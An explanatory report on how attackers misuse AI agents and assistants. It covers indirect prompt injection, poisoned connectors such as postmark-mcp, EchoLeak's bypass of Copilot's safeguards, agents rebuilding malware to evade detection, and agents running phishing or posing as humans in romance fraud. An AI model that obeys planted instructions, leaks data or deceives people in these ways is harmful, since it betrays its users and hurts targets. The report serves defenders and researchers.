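# Misuse of AI assistants and agents by attackers, and how it is detected and attributed

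## What does it mean to misuse an AI agent, and who is involved?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call other programs, such as a mail service, a file search or a command line, to carry out a task. An AI assistant is a product built on the same technology that answers and acts for one user, often with access to that user's mail and files. Both need permission to read, write and send things on somebody's behalf, and misuse means an attacker benefits from those permissions. Some attackers direct an agent themselves, for example to write fraudulent messages or break into a network. Others take over somebody else's agent that has a legitimate purpose.

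In either case, someone first has to notice that an agent's activity is harmful, which is called detection. The next step is attribution, which means establishing which account, instruction and person were behind an action. Both steps depend on how agents work and who holds the records.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox without other software, called scaffolding, to do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the software shows the model a list of available tools, the model produces a structured request for one of them (a tool call), the software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it may influence the next request. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that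 "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise the week's mail. The model first requests a list of the messages since Monday, and the mail service returns their senders and subjects. The model then requests the messages one by one, and their full text is added to its input. After dozens of calls, it produces a summary. By then the input contains the employee's one-sentence request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and several thousand words by whoever wrote to the employee that week.

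The software around the model holds the key or token that the mail service checks, so the model itself needs no password. The agent can do whatever the token allows, regardless of which piece of text prompted the request. Organisations often grant agents more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

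A connector is software that links an agent to a service such as a mailbox. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 30 prominent agents supported it, and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The standard's designers require the user's explicit consent before any tool call, but concede that the protocol cannot enforce this. Among the indexed agents, three command-line products asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email could start an agent that then ran with no human involved.

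Each turn of the loop can leave a record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. It says developers and deployers should keep this material because public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that full logs grow very large and repetitive. They add that an agent may act differently on what looks like the same prompt, so running the task again may not show what happened the first time.

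### Who holds which part of the record

The provider is the company that hosts the model. The deploying organisation gives the agent its task, tools and permissions, and the user makes requests to it. The operator is whoever directs the agent, honestly or not, and the target is the person or organisation an attack is aimed at. The same person or organisation can have several of these roles. For example, when an attacker gets a firm's assistant to leak the firm's documents, the firm is both the deploying organisation and the target.

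| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Text going into and out of the model, with time, session and account | What the tools did outside the model; the operator's own software |
| Deploying organisation | Tool calls, mail and file access, as far as it logs them | Who wrote the outside content that the agent read, and why |
| User | The answer and, in some products, the steps towards it | Often the individual tool calls |
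| Connector supplier | Requests to its own connector and the data in them | The whole conversation and other connectors, if the host application keeps them apart |
| Target | The message, the network traffic or the loss | The provider, session and account behind the agent |
| Attacker who operates an agent | The agent's instructions, tools and results | What the provider has noticed |
| Attacker who hijacks an agent | The planted content and whatever comes back | Most of the agent's other work |

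*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) calls the split between what the provider and those outside can see an "observability gap". The provider can connect a model call to an account but does not see what the agent did in the world. The target can see what the agent did to it but not which account was responsible, so neither can trace the harm to the account using only its own evidence. In the mail example, the provider's log might contain the text of every message the assistant read, while the proof that a message was sent would be in the mail service's log.

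The gap is narrower when one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, because that company controls the scaffolding and has more of the context. It is wider when an agent's operator runs the model on their own machines, because no provider then has a log to search.

Connector suppliers should see little of a user's conversation, because the Model Context Protocol is designed so that the application the user runs keeps the full conversation and each connector receives only the information it needs. How well this separation holds depends on how well the application enforces it.

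Users and outsiders often have limited information about what an agent is doing. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave a detailed trace of their actions, and 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The researchers relied on public documentation up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so some may do more than their makers had documented.

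### Three routes to misuse

The simplest way for an attacker to misuse an agent is to operate it. The attacker opens or steals an account with a provider, then writes the task and chooses the tools. If the account is stolen, the provider's log shows an innocent customer's name. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers rent hosted models because these are easy to obtain and the most capable. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. Attackers can also steal the keys an agent uses to identify itself to other services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say this is easy when keys never change, are shared by several agents, or are poorly protected. Insiders may not need to steal anything. The same agencies give a hypothetical example in which an employee outside the IT group asks a patching agent to install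 an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

In a second kind of misuse, the operator is honest and the attacker works through content that the agent reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person typing to a model was the one trying to subvert it. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application fetches web pages or opens emails, an attacker can place instructions in them without ever using the application. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built. An attacker could leave the text on a page for a search to retrieve, or email it to the victim. The possible targets they listed included personal assistants that can read and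 send emails and access personal data with no human in between, though few people had such an assistant in early 2023.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection works. For example, a recruiter's software may ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can treat commands and data separately. A language model, however, only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C accepts that such measures help but doubts that any will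 solve the problem completely, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data.

The remaining route is through the connector. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an entry in an American research non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers attackers who compromise a harmless tool that an agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or redirecting its output. Other attackers publish a new tool and wait for people to install it. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* warns that the public registries for such tools may be largely unregulated, and a name close to that of a legitimate tool helps attackers get theirs installed. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* notes that attackers have already used a poisoned MCP connector to take private user data in a real attack.

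A bad connector can affect more than its own function. The model reads the connector's description along with the rest of its input, so a calendar tool's description can include an instruction about how to use the mail tool, even if the application keeps the two programs strictly apart. This is also prompt injection, but an investigator has to look in a different place and may have to suspect more of the agent's work. A hostile email affects the tasks in which the agent reads it, while an altered connector can affect every task until someone removes it.

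### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the administrators had given it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a licence to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

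Hardy asked who was to blame, since the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when the administrators granted the licence. He concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the user and the licence and could not keep the two apart. His remedy was what computer scientists call a capability, a token that both identifies one particular file and authorises the program to write to it. The user could not then have directed the compiler to write to the billing file, having no capability for that file to hand over.

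An office assistant is a deputy in this sense because it acts with the employee's authority over the mailbox. A stranger who writes to the employee lacks that authority, but gains the use of it if the message steers the assistant into sending something. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in multi-agent systems, describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists token theft, in which an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else, as a separate threat. This distinction helps with detection because a copied credential may appear in an unfamiliar place, whereas a confused deputy uses the right credential from the right machine.

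Surapani and colleagues apply the idea to each tool call by asking who passed authority to the agent and where the content that prompted the call came from. A mailbox complicates both questions because the agent needs permission to use it and strangers can leave text in it.

The analogy is limited because Hardy could fix his compiler, at least in principle, whereas David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and thinks designers can only limit the damage. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between developers: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant under this rule could summarise strangers' mail but could not send anything while doing so. This would protect users, but it would also stop the assistant from reading a message and then acting on it, which is much of what people want an assistant for.

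### Living off the land, and a forwarded contract

Intruders learned some time ago to abuse tools and processes already present on a victim's systems instead of bringing their own software. The American cyber security agency CISA (2024), in a guide with the NSA, the FBI and other partners, calls this "living off the land". The intruder doesn't have to write malware, and defenders have less to find. Administrators use the same tools every day for legitimate work, and default logs often lack the detail needed to distinguish their activity from an intruder's. CISA's test teams, which attack organisations with their consent or under the agency's authority over federal networks, used these methods, and defenders rarely noticed.

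An office assistant is well suited to this style of attack because the organisation has installed it, trusts it and uses it to handle documents. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attacks in which data leaves through an agent's tools "as part of a seemingly legitimate action", such as sending an email or updating a customer record.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize the week's mail. The firm has given the assistant a connector that can read and send mail from the employee's mailbox. The summary reads well. Some days later, a colleague notices that a contract from that mailbox went to an address outside the firm at about the time the assistant was working. The employee did not ask for this and does not know the address. The mail log shows the correct account, a valid token and an operation the assistant had permission to perform. A hidden instruction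 in one of the messages could have produced that entry, but so could an altered connector, a stranger with the employee's credentials, or a mistake by the assistant.

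## How have attackers got assistants to pass on documents?

The assistant in the contract example could open the employee's private mail, read messages from strangers and send mail to anyone. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same kind of theft wherever a system has all three abilities. The attacker puts instructions in a message to the employee, and the assistant reads them and sends out the private mail. Removing any one of the three abilities stops this kind of theft, although an assistant that cannot send anything could still delete files or give its user a false summary.

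Attackers can also get documents out through tools other than email. MITRE defines exfiltration through agent tools as putting sensitive information into a tool's inputs so that the tool sends it to an inbox, document or server the attacker controls. Any tool that can write something can be used this way, including one that edits a shared file or generates an image. A link can also carry data, because a web address can contain text and the server that receives the request can record it. By June 2025, Willison had seen thefts of this general kind in about a dozen products.

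As with Hardy's compiler, each step can be authorised, since the assistant is allowed to read the mail, search the mailbox and send messages. Access controls normally check one request at a time, so they do not detect when three permitted operations together result in theft.

Attackers can steal documents through an assistant by using indirect prompt injection or a malicious connector. Two cases from 2025 each illustrate one of these methods.

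### EchoLeak: a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Before answering, it searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes its answers more useful, but it also puts text from outsiders in the same input as the company's own documents.

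In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could exploit this with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could take any data in Copilot's context (its input at the time). The researchers named it EchoLeak and described it as the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI product, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

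Microsoft had already given Copilot a classifier to catch injected instructions and a mechanism to remove links that could carry data out, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University. The attack got past both. The sender needed no account with the victim's organisation and could steal the data from anywhere on the internet.

Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not obtained sensitive user data.

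EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, with no known victims. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but this means only that the attack worked on a product people were using. Microsoft's assurance about user data depends on its own records, and about four months passed between the researchers' report and the finished fix.

### postmark-mcp: real theft through a connector

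Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. In 2025 someone copied the code of its official MCP connector from a public repository and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a registry that developers install packages from. The copy worked properly for fifteen versions. In version 1.0.16, the author added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to a server outside the user's organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

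The security company Koi discovered the theft when its package-checking software flagged the change in behaviour. Its researchers traced the receiving address to what looked like another project by the same developer. They said the material at risk included password resets, invoices, internal memos and confidential documents. The added line affected only mail sent through the connector, so it did not give the author access to the rest of a user's mailbox.

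This was real abuse, but nobody has established how many people it affected. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, or 3,000 to 15,000 a day in total. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If that total is right, the weekly rate cannot have lasted long. Some of those downloads may have been of earlier, harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many times. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim.

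The developer did not reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep sending him mail. Postmark said it had no involvement in the package and had not published a connector on npm before the incident. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

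The postmark-mcp theft did not require prompt injection, so even a model that perfectly resisted hidden instructions would have leaked the same mail. An assistant asked the connector to send a message to the right person and received confirmation that it had been sent. Code that the model did not see added the extra recipient.

Other attackers have since targeted connectors. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes GlassWorm, self-copying malware that got into MCP packages across more than 150 code repositories. The company also reviewed 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that provide connectors, and found security weaknesses in 40% of them. This suggests that attackers have many connectors to choose from besides those they publish themselves, though a weakness is not evidence of a theft.

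### Demonstrations from 2026

Researchers have since shown that assistants can leak data through ordinary business processes, such as customer support and identity checks. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* presents three demonstration attacks by researchers at the security company Trend Micro.

In one case, researchers built an agent that read customer support tickets from a database and wrote replies that customers could see. The database also held authentication tokens and API keys, which allow software to sign in to a service. The agent's account had access to these secrets, which customers could not read. A ticket containing planted instructions led the agent to make two tool calls, which looked up the secrets and posted them in the reply thread, where the supposed customer could collect them.

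The connector in this test was advertised as having read-only access to the database, but the attack depended on a flaw that let the agent write to it. The connector's packaged version had been downloaded more than 100,000 times. The security company Datadog disclosed the flaw in August 2025, after the developers had stopped supporting the connector, but the vulnerable package stayed available on Docker Hub, a public software library, until early 2026. TrendAI reported it to Docker on 28 January. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and then removed the package.

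Banks and other firms use automated systems to extract details from customers' passports. In another TrendAI test, the researchers used a passport image to make such a system pass on other customers' records. The third test also began with a support ticket, but the agent encrypted customers' email addresses instead of stealing them. The researchers reproduced that attack on three agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

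TrendAI argues that conventional defences cannot detect these attacks, because the text passing through the firewall appears harmless and the agent uses tables that the access controls allow it to use. This is persuasive for the passport system but less so for the support agent, which broke a deliberate limit by writing through a read-only connector. A properly working connector would have blocked that route out, but the agent could still have read the secrets, and a support agent normally needs some way to reply to customers.

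Browser assistants expose more of a user's data at once because they work inside accounts the user has already signed in to. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in different ways over about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, demonstrated an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar by starting one of nine built-in tasks. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting a task but did not check that a person had clicked.

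Manifold rated the problem high severity in the default settings and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, in which case the reading happened silently. The attack used a false request that appeared to come from the user and needed no hostile email or web page, so a defence that screens only outside content would have missed it. The July findings also included an attack through an agent's memory, the information it keeps for later use.

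In August, another security company, Zenity, presented attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants at the Black Hat security conference. These too were demonstrations. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge, and reports that the researchers could get agents to steal information without the user clicking anything. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes account takeovers, phishing and unauthorised Amazon purchases.

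Zenity had told Anthropic and OpenAI about the problems in late 2025 and early 2026, and SecurityWeek reported that neither had fixed them by the time of the presentation. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI was about to close Atlas, on 9 August. Microsoft, by contrast, had fixed the EchoLeak flaw before the researchers published their findings.

### How common are real attacks?

Most published counts come from the public web, which researchers can search without access to anyone's mailbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined about half of one month's pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of websites, and added results from two services that scan the internet. Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described individual cases from live websites,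 as did Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Check Point Research instead used the prompts that its security products inspect.

| Source | What it examined | What it found | Attempts to take data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus two scanning services | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Not among the main aims reported |
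| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion web pages | Malicious injections up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026; no total given | A small number, with low sophistication |
| Unit 42 | Websites in its own security data | 12 cases described; no total given | 1 of the 12 |
| Forcepoint | Public websites | 10 verified cases | Theft of API keys among the aims |
| Check Point Research | Prompts seen by its security products | Long malicious prompts up about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of prompts | No separate figure |

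Injections appear to be rare on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl part of their data, or about eight in every million addresses. The websites' own authors had placed about 80% of them. Many were attempts to stop AI systems from copying a site's content, to identify automated visitors, or to get a more favourable description of a product. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections, so a large share came from people reusing the same few texts.

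Counting instructions meant for AI systems takes a lot of checking. Khodayari and colleagues began with 31,206 passages that matched known patterns, but only about half were such instructions. The rest included tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Google had the same difficulty and filtered its results with its Gemini model and then with human reviewers. Both searches started from familiar phrases, so they could miss instructions with unusual wording.

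Injected instructions often fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing instructions found on the web. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when the software gave them the page as plain text. When the software preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The instructions were mostly crude and written for any AI system that might read them. An attacker who knew which assistant a company used, and could test messages against it beforehand, might do better.

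Google saw experiments and pranks and concluded that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published techniques at scale, while Unit 42 described the same kind of activity as already "actively weaponized". They disagree partly because Unit 42 had little information about which attacks succeeded and so rated their severity by what the attacker wanted. An instruction to delete a company's database counts as critical on this scale even if no agent would carry it out.

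The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). In the only attempted data theft among its twelve examples, the attacker sought information such as a company's contact list. On data theft, Google's more cautious reading fits the evidence better, at least up to February 2026.

Check Point's figures are more recent and suggest faster growth. A fivefold increase to nearly 1% implies a starting point of about 0.2% in March. Detections of short malicious prompts stayed broadly stable over the same period. Check Point reasons that long ones are more likely to come from material that an agent reads, such as documents and web pages, and infers that indirect injection is increasing. The company did not trace each prompt to its source, and it acknowledges that agents were processing more long documents in general.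 Some of the increase could therefore be harmless text that the detector mistook for an attack.

Check Point says these attacks have become routine, citing in part the web study by Khodayari and colleagues and the ten Forcepoint cases. Those findings are already in the table, so they are not additional evidence. Check Point's new evidence is a rise in detections in its own traffic, which does not show how many agents obeyed the instructions or lost data.

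Email is a larger gap in the evidence because web archives do not contain private mailboxes. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a real phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and their assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the messages had a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden text that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its other real-world examples included an invoice with hidden text instructing an assistant to add a false change of payment details to its summary.

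These attackers were mostly trying to get money or to persuade a person to open something. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacks on agents. Attackers have certainly started to try indirect injection outside laboratories, but postmark-mcp, which worked by changing a connector, is a better-established example of document or mail theft than any of the injection cases.

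### What do the defences prevent?

A patch closes a particular hole, but the product still combines private data, outside content and a way to send information out, so another attack on it may succeed. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once because it runs Copilot itself. Software that people install on their own machines is harder to fix, as with the postmark-mcp copies and the outdated database connector.

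Vendors therefore try to make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them, and uses these to train Gemini and separate detection models. Google then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a defence switched on. Gavish reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks but gives no rates. The only percentage given, a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic attack data, measures how much test material Google can produce, not how many attacks get through.

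Even a low failure rate among assistants can matter when sending an email costs almost nothing. If an attack worked on 1% of assistants, an attacker who reached 1,000 of them could expect about ten successes. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and David C similarly thinks that training reduces the risk without removing its cause. An assistant's failure rate doesn't measure how well separate monitors catch the attacks that get through, which also depends on how many false alarms an organisation can tolerate.

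Other defences can work even when the model fails to recognise an attack. Google uses fixed rules to clean web addresses, control which tools an agent may use in sequence, and require the user's confirmation for some actions. A rule could, for instance, prevent an assistant from sending mail after it has read a message from outside the company. The rule would work however convincing the message was, if the software enforced it correctly and covered every way data could leave. It would also block some legitimate work, such as sending customers documents they had requested by email.

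Asking the user to confirm actions keeps more of that work possible but also has weaknesses. Stav Cohen of Zenity advises people not to rely on permission pop-ups, and Notebookcheck reports that Zenity defeated Claude's confirmation mode. A confirmation screen can also show only the information available to the software. In the postmark-mcp case, a user who checked the assistant's request would have seen the correct recipient and message, because the connector added the hidden copy afterwards. Barracuda recommends human approval specifically for payments and changes to suppliers' details, where a person can check the request with the supplier before agreeing.

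Cohen's main advice is to assume that an attacker will take over the agent and to remove any access it does not need. That means keeping an AI browser out of the user's main mailbox and cloud services, and limiting the sites on which it can act. This is less convenient but reduces what an attacker can steal, even with a new method.

Connectors need separate protection, since a restriction on the model does not control code that runs outside it. Koi recommends checking each new version of a package before installation, a service it sells. One check at the start is not enough, because postmark-mcp had fifteen harmless versions before the one that copied emails. A mail server that blocked unapproved outside addresses could also have stopped the hidden copies, if the connector's mail had to pass through it. In the contract example, an assistant that could write drafts but not send them could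 not have emailed the contract by itself. But if the employee then sent a draft through a connector like postmark-mcp, the connector's author would still receive a copy.

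## How is phishing automated with agents, and does it work better?

Phishing means sending a message that poses as something legitimate to get the recipient to open a link, give up a password or pay money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. In phishing, the attacker normally operates the agent and the victim is a person, unlike in EchoLeak, which deceived an organisation's own assistant.

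A spear phishing campaign involves researching the targets, writing the messages, setting up domains and servers, sending the messages, and following up with anyone who responds. Attackers used to choose between tailoring their messages and sending a lot of them, because a person had to do the research. Agents can now do much of this work cheaply. Researchers have also tested whether people fall for the resulting messages more often.

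### From research assistant to campaign operator

Attackers used AI early on to research phishing targets. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to devise a persona or scenario that might get a reply. In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were asking models to map the hierarchies of finance, security and human resources departments in large companies. Knowing these hierarchies helps attackers tailor messages to the people with the most valuable access.

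In those cases, a person asked a model questions and used the answers. As of February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen attackers show interest in agents that could automate spear phishing, but no evidence that anyone was using them. By September, a new report from the group, quoted by Gizmodo, described attackers upgrading older scripts into "highly autonomous systems".

### GTG-20006

The most detailed public example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic labels the groups it catches abusing AI "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group". It considers the methods and targets of one of them, GTG-20006, consistent with Russian state espionage.

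The group had built workflows around Claude that covered most of a phishing operation. Some researched and registered domains and configured the mail servers. Others sent the messages and checked for signs that an attack had succeeded. The person in charge stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' "skills", which are saved instructions that Claude Code loads for a particular kind of task. Across the cyber operations in its report, Anthropic found that humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

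Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group targeted, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's count includes some that may have appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Fewer had confirmed losses. One part of the operation took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. The group also exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components.

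It gained access mainly through device code phishing. Typing a password on a television or meeting-room screen is awkward, so many services let people approve such a device by entering a short code on their phone or computer. The attacker persuades the victim to approve the attacker's device instead. The sign-in page is genuine, so checking the web address won't reveal the attack.

Besides phishing, the group tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach people connected with Ukraine, took over WhatsApp accounts, and used stolen credentials to break into a North African government technology authority and copy more than 300,000 national identity records. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic doesn't report how many phishing messages the group sent or how many recipients they deceived. The case is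 good evidence that agents can run a phishing operation with little human work, but not that their messages were more convincing than a person's.

### Keeping the conversation going

Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation, which used to limit how many victims one person could handle. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals build an online relationship with someone and then steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff used scripts to make first contact and build trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

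The researchers then tested whether an agent could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they had been led to believe were people, but one was an agent, which kept up the pretence throughout. Volunteers reported more trust in the agent, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. The size of the gap is uncertain because those percentages represent only about ten people and four people, and agreeing to a request in an experiment is very different from handing over savings.

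One of Anthropic's fraud cases, GTG-15001, shows the same division of labour in a real business. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins.

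About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, gig workers hired by the studio. They took live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do. This made the other profiles more believable. Another company's AI model suggested replies for the workers to tap, so even the human profiles were partly automated. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

### Do people click more often?

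Researchers usually measure how well phishing works by sending people harmless imitations and counting how many open the link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early trial with 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. The researchers' tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email. The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing and randomly divided them into four groups.

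Among people who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails written with human help. Similar studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to just over 70%. The comparison also favoured the AI because it tailored each email to its recipient, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

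Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% per email sent. The researchers call these people "compromised", though clicking only took them to a page explaining the study. The trial shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether they click on AI-written phishing more often than on phishing written by people.

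*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of personalised emails. It covered all 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of their regular security training. Starting from an email address, software searched the web, summarised the first five results into a profile, picked a suitable invented sender and wrote the message. The software followed these steps in a fixed order, using small models on one graphics card, so it was simpler than an agent that chooses its own tools. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes to research and two to write each one.

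| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | Rate among staff with public profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | about 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | about 4.9% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. Their 10.0% rate is a share of emails sent, whereas the table uses emails delivered for every group. On that basis, the personalised AI emails had 2.5 to 2.8 times the click rate of the generic ones.

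That ratio probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The software could write personalised emails only for staff it could find online, while most of the generic emails went to staff it could not find. Some staff with public profiles also received generic emails, and they clicked more often than their less visible colleagues. Among staff with public profiles, the personalised AI emails were clicked about 1.5 times as often as the generic AI email and about twice as often as the generic human one. These comparisons are less precise, because only about 300 of these staff received each generic email. The emails also differed in subject. The human-written generic email was a password reset, the AI one was a survey, and many of the personalised ones were invitations to conferences or collaborations.

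More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Among staff with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on a personalised AI email, compared with 5.6% and 5.3% for the generic ones. The researchers found that long profiles led the software to paraphrase and drift off topic, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with emails from strangers.

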